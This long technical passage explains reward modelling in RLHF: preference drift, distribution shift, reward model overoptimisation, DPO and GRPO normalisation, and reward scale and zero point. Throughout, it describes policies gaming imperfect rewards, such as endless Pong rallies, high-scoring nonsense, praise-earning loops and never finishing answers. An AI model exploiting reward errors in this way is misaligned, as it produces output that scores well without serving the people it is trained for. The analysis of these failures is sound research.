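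In other experiments, the preferences changed suddenly. The gap grew to as much as 20 percentage points when the change reversed most of the labels and came late, leaving few examples of the new preferences and many of the old ones.

Discounting old comparisons could waste useful judgements if people's preferences have not changed. With a factor of 0.95, 100 periods of data have the same total weight as about 20 periods of new data. In a test without drift, however, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. The method also needs a date for each comparison. Son and colleagues simulated all the drift, so their results don't show how quickly real preferences change or how often the problem matters in practice.

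The same weights would also work for training a separate reward model, since the method begins with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Preference drift is therefore not a reason to choose direct policy updates over a learned reward model, or the reverse.

In other direct methods, the learning target can change even when people's opinions stay the same. When online DPO uses the policy's implicit reward to score the policy's own answers, every update also changes the scoring. Deep COACH can learn from out-of-date praise in its replay buffer. It has no reward model to recompute the old signals, so an engineer would have to discount them, discard them or ask the trainer again.

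## When the policy moves beyond the reward model's data

If engineers stop refitting the reward model, the policy has a fixed objective, and the critic's estimates and stored rewards no longer go out of date. But the policy keeps changing, and it eventually behaves in ways that none of the comparisons cover. This is distribution shift, a difference between the behaviour a model learned from and the behaviour it now scores. The reward model can only extrapolate to the new behaviour, and training pushes the policy towards whatever gets the highest score, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

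### Collecting all the comparisons at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation in which the system collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. It used 700 comparisons on the robot tasks, the same as the full system, and 5,000 on the Atari games, where the full system used 5,500. The results were poor, and careless judges can't explain them because a program made the comparisons from the true reward.

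The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part could behave strangely. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same pattern. This is probably because an untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips contained many misses and few winning shots. In later clips, a judge could have preferred a winning shot to continuing the rally, but nobody judged later clips in this version.

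### Spreading the comparisons out

The full system collects some comparisons before training and the rest as the policy changes. On the robot tasks, 25% of the comparisons came from a policy with random weights. On the Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 did. For Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would permanently learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

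After that, new comparisons arrived more and more slowly. On the Atari games, the rate was roughly proportional to 5/(5 + T), where T is the number of steps so far, in millions. By this formula, about 30% of these comparisons arrive in the first tenth of a 50-million-step run and about 25% in the second half.

The late comparisons are few and could have little influence among the many early ones. On the Atari games, the reward model therefore trained only on a buffer of the last 3,000 comparisons. Once all 5,500 have arrived, the newest 300 make up 10% of this buffer, compared with about 5% of the full set. The oldest 2,500, which include all the comparisons of random play, no longer affect the model. It may become worse at scoring early mistakes, which would matter if the policy started making them again. None of the ablations removed the buffer, so its benefit is unknown.

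### Errors that nobody sees

Errors in the reward model can accumulate when people judge only the current policy's behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines what people compare. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, while those it underrates disappear. The errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied behaviour.

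Features that the reward model underrates are probably a harder problem than those it overrates, because the policy stops producing them and judges then have no examples to compare. An overrated feature such as flattery will appear often in the outputs, so judges can mark it down.

Suppose a language model can answer with or without a worked example, the reference policy does each half the time, and both styles are equally good. The reward model scores answers with examples 2 points too low. With β = 0.5, the best policy under this reward model includes an example only 1.8% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs of new answers, only about 35 will then contain one answer of each style, compared with 500 under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, practically none will. The original comparisons still cover both styles, which is an argument against discarding them as the Atari buffer does.

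Engineers also have to decide how often to collect new comparisons. According to Casper and colleagues, collecting them too often wastes information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move to behaviour that the reward model scores inaccurately. This is hard to notice without fresh judgements of the policy's current behaviour. The two possible warning signs they suggest are a large KL divergence from the starting policy and growing disagreement among several reward models.

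### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

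The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. The other method was PPO, which most runs used without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

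- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

The score is 0 for the starting policy. The constant a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss, and both depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. Under the same formulas, the whole gain disappears at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for PPO, and beyond that point the answers are worse than before training.

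Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to distribution shift, because random error in the proxy would shrink the gain without turning it into a loss. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy then scores, on average, only 1 above average on the gold model, because part of its high proxy score is lucky noise. Distribution shift can lower the gold score itself. If longer answers were always better in the training data,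 for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable policy does not exploit a reward model faster, though it comes from only two sizes of a model that is several generations old.

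The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It is the same kind of network as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. The experiment also leaves out cases where people's choices don't reflect what they want.

### How far the comparisons allow the policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

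√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineer allows, in nats. If log M is the smaller of the two, allowing the policy to move further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. The allowance should therefore grow with log M, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify about 4.6 more nats.

The proof treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. To test the log M part, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, then used the trained models to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt.

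For the smallest reward model and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the gains from increasing M clearly diminish fast. The evidence for the exact form is weaker because log M explained 99.0%. However, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger models. Aouad and colleagues did not use human comparisons or train a policy, so engineers can't yet rely on the formula to set a KL allowance for PPO.

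### What the KL penalty prevents

Casper and colleagues note that without the KL penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. But the penalty contains no information about which answers the reward model has misjudged.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than all other answers. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the best policy writes it 0.7% of the time, compared with 96% at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty keeps the bad answer rare, but it would limit a rare and much better kind of answer just as much.

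In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL divergence it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, so the gap between predicted and real quality was larger. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Early stopping still helps if the engineer knows when to stop. Only the gold score shows the peak, and a real project doesn't have that score, so someone has to judge new answers during training.

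### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Policies trained with DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a similar method whose loss stops pushing two answers apart once the chosen one leads by a set margin. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

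With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the similar curves don't prove that the decline has the same cause as in PPO.

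For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons indicated whether the policy was writing better summaries. A fall in the probability of the chosen answers was not a reliable sign either, because win rates at first improved as that probability fell and declined only after it had fallen further.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the many policies that fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B the same probability, so a policy that gives each answer a probability of one third has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%.

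If the rewards were equal, the KL penalty in reinforcement learning would favour a policy identical to the reference policy over one that differs from it. DPO's loss has no such term for answers outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained a network on a single comparison in a small artificial task, and all three methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

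### Repeated rounds of human comparisons

The most direct remedy, which online DPO also uses, is to collect judgements of the policy's new answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this becomes necessary because the first reward model learns from the starting model's answers, most of which are fairly poor, so its scores become less reliable as the answers improve.

Anthropic calls its version of this remedy "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each round, the researchers collect human comparisons of the latest policies' answers, add them to the existing comparisons, and train new reward models and policies. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta, the developer of Llama 2, typically ran a round each week. Meta also kept its original 1.5 million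 open-source comparisons in its training data throughout, which helps preserve evidence about behaviour that later policies no longer show.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that human evaluators found the resulting models significantly better. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fresh data, because the model trained on it also had about 20% more data in total than the earlier one, better training settings, and a reward model that could read 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the two companies have not fully released their data and training details, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison.

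Anthropic's researchers also noticed the risk that Casper and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which limits what people can compare in the next round.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

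b × d × log k

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, two rounds covering the same total distance would increase the gain by 69%. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good for its own starting policy as the first one was, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. The formula must also fail for very short rounds, because it predicts that the gain would grow without limit as rounds are added.

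### Updating the reward model without new judgements

Some methods try to keep the reward model current without asking anyone to judge the new answers. MetaRM, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes, reuses the original comparisons. Each update has two steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm adjusts the reward model to increase the differences between their scores.
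2. The algorithm then trains the adjusted model on the original human comparisons in the usual way.

*MetaRM* (2024) aims to make the reward model learn most from the original comparisons that also help it tell the changed policy's answers apart. It reports that an ordinary reward model's scores for these new answers mostly differed by less than 0.2, which is too little to predict more than a 55% chance that one answer would be preferred to another. MetaRM did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original data. But larger score differences between new answers help only if the better answers score higher, and held-out comparisons of old answers don't test that.

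A more recent method, R2M, updates the reward model after every policy update. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model. These are the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes an answer, and they change as the policy changes. For each prompt, the system treats the answer with the highest predicted reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trains the reward model on that pair. This training updates only the final scoring layer and the component that processes the hidden states, so it adds little computation.

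The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model's answers on two tasks, general chat and summarisation. The chat figures are adjusted for length. All the trained policies used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
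|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labelled comparisons, then frozen | 30.5% | 22.8% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own choices | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise reduced the Llama result to 25.4%, below the frozen model. Updating the scoring layer alone helped a little in chat but did considerably worse than a frozen model on summaries, so updating a reward model does not always improve results.

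After training with R2M, the reward model's accuracy on held-out chat comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that R2M improves the reward model and helps prevent overoptimisation. However, the test used recorded answers rather than answers from the newly trained policies, so it doesn't directly measure how well the reward model performs under distribution shift.

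In R2M, the new labels come from the reward model's own scores, not from people or an answer key. If the model overrates long answers, it will tend to label the longest answer as chosen, and training on those labels will strengthen the bias. The hidden states may help it detect some mistakes, but any that remain in its scores will carry over into its training data.

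## The scale and zero point of a learned reward

A reward model trained on human comparisons learns only the differences between rewards, and the size of those differences depends on an assumption about how consistently people choose. Even a model that predicts every choice correctly therefore does not fully determine the policy's objective. Engineers have to set the zero point and scale, usually by normalisation, which shifts and rescales the rewards to a chosen mean and spread.

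### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, and with language models it can differ by prompt. A reward model might score every answer to a cooking question between 9 and 11 and every answer to a legal question between −2 and 0, even though the cooking answers are no better.

The scale of a learned reward depends on how often people disagree. If nine people in ten prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model puts the rewards log 9, or about 2.2, apart. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, and under that assumption the same votes imply a gap of 2.8. A model that halved every gap before applying the logistic function would imply a gap of 4.4. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that changing the assumed noise by scaling the gaps is equivalent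 to rescaling the reward, so the comparisons can't show which version is right.

If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops. With plain gradient descent on one such pair, the gap grows by about 2.3 each time the number of updates increases tenfold. Regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, limits the gap. Christiano and colleagues adjusted this penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Two engineers could therefore fit the same comparisons and rank every answer identically, but end up with rewards on different scales.

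Perfectly consistent judges reveal even less. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. On average, the gamble earns 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who never makes a mistake prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the choices don't show whether the agent should gamble. Judges who make mistakes reveal the difference in principle, because they choose the safe outcome over the win more often when the win is smaller. But under the Bradley–Terry model they would do so about once in 8,100 comparisons for a win of 9 and once in 60,000 for a win of 11, too rarely for most projects to measure directly.

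*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers judges who also take into account what is likely to happen after a clip ends. It proves that such judges' ranking of all possible clips determines the reward except for an added constant and a positive multiplier, so even a complete ranking does not fix the reward's zero point or scale.

### Why the scale matters

If the objective is only to maximise return, multiplying every reward by 10 does not change which policy is best. The scale matters once the objective contains a second term. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy depends on the reward divided by β. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gave the better answer a probability of 73%. A gap of 4 would give it 98%. If training the reward model for longer widens the gap from 1 to 4, it weakens the KL penalty as much as cutting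 β to 0.25 would. A larger reward scale also weakens an entropy bonus in the same way.

The scale also affects the speed of learning. A plain policy-gradient update is proportional to the advantage, so rewards ten times as large produce steps ten times as large. Many optimisers rescale their steps, which cancels much of this effect but does not restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The critic's errors also grow tenfold, so a squared-error loss grows a hundredfold.

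Learning from comparisons avoids one problem of scale. In an ablation, Christiano and colleagues instead trained the reward model by regression to predict each clip's true total reward. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the regression was difficult. Neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to between −1 and 1, which in effect left only the sign. They did not clip the robot rewards, because their relative sizes matter for learning.

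### When the zero matters

Suppose an agent can stop after 1 step or continue for 10. If each step has a reward of +0.1, stopping earns 0.1 and continuing earns 1.0, so the agent should continue. If each step has a reward of −0.1, the totals are −0.1 and −1.0, so it should stop. Comparisons between 5-step clips can't distinguish these two rewards, because changing +0.1 to −0.1 lowers each clip's total by 1.0.

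Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the task. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world with a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments on grid worlds that end at a goal, reward models fitted in the usual way performed catastrophically without a workaround, with both human and computer-generated preferences.

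If every run has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return, so the best policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues created this safer setting by removing the endings of the robot tasks and hiding those of the Atari games from the agent. They did this to avoid giving hints about the goal, but Knox and colleagues suggest that the lack of a fixed zero point may partly explain why fixed-length tasks are so common in this research.

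Comparisons of whole runs can determine the zero point. If people see the 1-step run next to the 10-step run, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose the longer one 71% of the time when the reward is +0.1 a step and 29% of the time when it is −0.1. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows more generally that if judges see everything that happens and choose with this kind of noise, enough comparisons of whole runs determine every return up to one shared constant, which does not affect the best policy. But whole runs take much longer to watch than clips of one or two seconds.

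Knox and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to assume instead that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best possible ones. Contrastive preference learning, described earlier, makes the same assumption. If adding a constant to the reward makes reaching the goal the worst plan instead of the best, it also changes the regrets, and therefore the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues prove that enough such comparisons determine which policies are best, even if the judges never make a mistake. The proof assumes that judges recognise the best action, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well.

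This problem mostly does not arise in language model training, because each complete answer receives a single reward and a constant adds the same amount to long and short answers. The zero point matters again if some answers are given scores from outside the reward model. Suppose that unfinished answers receive a fixed −1. If the reward model scores ordinary answers to some prompt at about −3, the policy earns a higher reward on that prompt by never finishing.

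### Praise that adds up

People who train an agent with "good" and "bad" keys don't use them symmetrically, so the silence between the two may not be a true zero. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the signals from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more approval than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear 10 lines a game gave more approval than disapproval.

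This generosity creates the positive circuits described earlier, but trainers can create them without being generous overall. In the grid-world experiment, about a third of the trainers gave no more approval than disapproval, but half of the mostly negative trainers still left at least one loop with a positive total.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people create such loops because they think of feedback as a message. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a garden path to a house without stepping on the flower beds. Each person rated 24 separate moves on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The researchers added up the feedback for a six-step loop that went up the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, so a dog trained to maximise its total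 reward would have kept repeating the loop.

Most of these people thought that the dogs took future rewards into account. When asked, 92% said that a dog would prefer being scolded twice and then praised four times to nothing at all. They seem to have meant praise as a sign that a move was correct, and to have expected the dog to understand this. Seventeen of them broadly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 judged where the dog was standing, and often praised it for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. An agent that maximises this second kind of feedback can earn praise by walking up and down the path, without entering the garden.

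In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog whose scripted behaviour improved over several days. On the last day it walked the same loop, and 24 of them still gave it net positive feedback, though the average had fallen to +0.67. People praised correct moves less as the dog improved, but still praised it on the two days when it made no mistakes. If feedback equalled the advantage, as COACH assumes, it would have dropped to zero by then. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues then had people teach algorithms that responded to their feedback, and again found a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

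Subtracting a constant from all feedback can stop an agent from gaining reward by moving in loops. If the constant is 1, a correct move scores 0 and a wrong one −2. But an agent that expects mostly negative feedback has a reason to end the run as soon as possible, and falling off a cliff may be the quickest way to do it. Knox and Stone rejected a version of this fix in which every signal is negative, because it would build in the assumption that the task is to reach a goal, and they wanted an algorithm that worked without that information.

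Heavy discounting limits the damage from a constant offset in the reward. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return, which is 100c at γ = 0.99 but only 3.3c at γ = 0.7. Knox and Stone found that earlier researchers had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 for human feedback, lower than is usual for programmed rewards, apparently without noticing the pattern.

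Making the task continue after the goal also helps, as the earlier grid-world results showed, but the benefit depends on how the algorithm learns. In Knox and Stone's later experiments, the positive bias still caused problems in continuing tasks when the algorithm updated nearby states more often than distant ones. This is probably because positive rewards raise the estimated values of frequently updated states first, which gives the agent a reason to stay among them.

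### Choosing a zero and a scale

The simplest normalisation subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues centred their rewards on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on the Atari games. These numbers are conventions. The small value for Atari let them keep the learning rate and entropy bonus they would have used with the games' real scores, but they note that they could have changed those settings instead. With a fixed entropy bonus, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.05 makes the bonus 20 times as strong relative to the reward.

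Subtracting the mean reward was safe because the agents' runs had no endings. In tasks where runs can end, it sets the zero point without any evidence for where zero should be. In the stop-or-continue example, every step has the same reward, so subtracting the mean makes them all 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer stopping or continuing, even if one is better.

Christiano and colleagues' system also normalises each reward model in the ensemble before averaging. Suppose that two of three models score clip A above clip B by 1, while the third, which has a larger scale, scores B above A by 10. The plain average favours B by 2.7. If normalisation shrinks the third model's gap to 1, the average favours A by 0.33. But a model with a small spread may have learned very little, and rescaling it amplifies its noise. None of their ablations removed normalisation, so its contribution to their results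 is unknown.

Before PPO, the InstructGPT researchers shifted the reward so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average. A positive score then means that an answer scored higher than the average labeller-written answer. The shift is the same constant for every prompt, so it can't remove differences between prompts, and it doesn't change the scale.

Clipping sets limits on the reward, for example −5 and 5, so that one extreme score can't dominate an update. All answers beyond the same limit receive the same score, so the reward no longer distinguishes the best of them from the rest. This may help if the most extreme scores are mostly mistakes.

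### How running statistics move the reward

Whitening means rescaling rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Engineers often use a running mean and standard deviation, which they update with each new batch of behaviour. This keeps the rewards in a convenient range, but the same behaviour receives a different reward as the policy changes, even if the reward model is fixed.

Suppose that the reward model scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0. The table shows the whitened rewards as the policy improves.

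| Share of good answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 10.1 |

The shift in the mean is harmless here because it affects both answers equally, but the growing gap weakens a KL penalty with a fixed β. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers and β = 1. The first whitened gap of 2 makes the best policy give the good answer 88% of the time. At 88%, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the gap rises to 3.1, for which the best policy is 96%. At 96%, the gap rises to 4.9 and the best policy is 99%. The gap keeps growing, and the policy ends up giving the good answer practically always. Without whitening, it would have stopped at 73%.

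In practice, a batch contains many prompts, and differences between them keep the standard deviation from collapsing, but they can also make it too large. Suppose the two answers to one prompt score 0 and 1 and the two answers to another score 10 and 11. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 5, so whitening shrinks the gap within each prompt from 1 to 0.2, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 5. Most of the spread comes from the arbitrary constant between the prompts, which is unrelated to which answers are better.

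When the mean and standard deviation used to whiten rewards change, the critic's estimates and any whitened rewards in a replay buffer go out of date, as they do after a refit of the reward model. Engineers can avoid this between refits by calculating both statistics once, on a fixed set of behaviour, but the resulting scale may suit the policy less well as the policy changes. They can also store the original scores and whiten them only when the algorithm uses them. This keeps the buffer consistent, but the critic still has to adapt.

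### Normalising within a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method for language models introduced in 2024, takes its zero and its scale from each prompt separately. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the algorithm estimates each answer's advantage as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean removes any constant attached to the prompt, and the method needs no critic.

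Dividing by the standard deviation is more controversial. In 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO also corrects an averaging rule that spread the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so that a long wrong answer received less penalty per token than a short one.

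Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. In a group of eight with four right answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. With seven right answers, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples them. The advantage of the rarer outcome changes most, with the single wrong answer going from −0.88 to −2.65.

According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), for large groups the strength of the update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it, where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Both are largest at p = 0.5. Without the division, the update for a prompt with a 50% success rate is about 25 times as strong as for one with a 99% success rate. With the division, it is about 5 times as strong. The division therefore raises the relative weight of prompts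 that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, but *What Broke & Why* goes too far in concluding that the formula gives these prompts the most weight.

The division also changes what the algorithm maximises, from the average success rate to the average of 2 arcsin √p, under which an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Whether this is a flaw depends on the application, since an engineer who wants to eliminate the last few failures might prefer it.

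Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises a different problem when the scores come from a reward model rather than an answer key. A group whose scores range from 2.00 to 2.01 produces advantages as large as one whose scores range from 1 to 4. The smaller difference may be noise, but the policy still takes a full-sized step towards the higher-scoring answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference affects the advantages. Dr. GRPO keeps the sizes of the differences, but this makes it sensitive to the reward model's scale.

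Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove errors in the group mean either. It only rescales them, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows for an algorithm that ignores groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, a right answer has a true advantage of 0.1. In the remaining groups of four, its advantage before division averages 0.28, because each of those groups contains at least one failure.

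### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Engineers usually judge reward models by their accuracy, the share of comparisons they predict correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy-gradient update also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues, examines the consequences.

Razin and colleagues focus on reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt differ. If two equally likely answers score 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages are ±0.005, and training hardly changes the policy. They prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly can produce it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one very good answer much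 higher than all the others, so the policy soon learns to write it, even though the remaining answers are in the wrong order.

Normalising all the scores together doesn't solve this. A reward model may give very different scores to answers the policy rarely produces, and nearly identical scores to the answers it usually produces. The overall spread of scores can then look normal while the policy learns very little from them.

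To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained five other reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After putting all the models on the same scale, they used each of the six to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They also trained one on ArmoRM's own scores.

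| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Measured by ArmoRM, the policy improved much more slowly with the compressed model than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With enough training, the less accurate models lose their advantage, because the policy's true quality stops rising sooner with them and can fall through overoptimisation.

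After one pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. The experiment does show that accuracy alone is not enough to ensure fast improvement.

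High variance alone does not guarantee a good policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own scores but not the best policies, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models. Variance depends on the answers a policy generates, so a good score on a public benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model will suit a given policy.

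Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the small score differences of an accurate model whose scores are close together, but it would enlarge the errors of a less accurate model just as much. The scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, however close together its scores are.

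### What direct updates avoid

The zero point of a learned reward matters when an algorithm adds up rewards over runs of different lengths, and the scale matters when it weighs the reward against something else or uses it to set the size of an update. Having a separate reward model does not by itself create a need for either. TAMER has such a model, but it takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so adding a constant to all the predictions, or multiplying them by a positive number, would not change its choice.

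The per-prompt constant cancels in DPO's loss, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, so engineers don't have to centre or whiten anything, and no running statistics change the loss during training. But they still have to choose β, which determines how far a preference of a given strength moves the policy from the reference policy. Depending on β, the same 73% preference can produce a policy that gives the preferred answer 73% of the time or practically always, and engineers can't tell from the comparisons which is right.

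The right β also depends on how careful the judges are. Suppose attentive judges would choose A 88% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2, but half the judges click at random. A then wins only 69% of the time, and the apparent gap shrinks to 0.8. With the same β, DPO moves the policy 40% as far, as if β had been 2.5 times as large. A separate reward model has the same bias, but rescaling its scores to a fixed standard deviation can correct it if the random clicks shrink all the gaps by a similar factor. Engineers can also check the spread of the reward model's scores before choosing β, whereas with DPO they usually have to train several policies and compare them.

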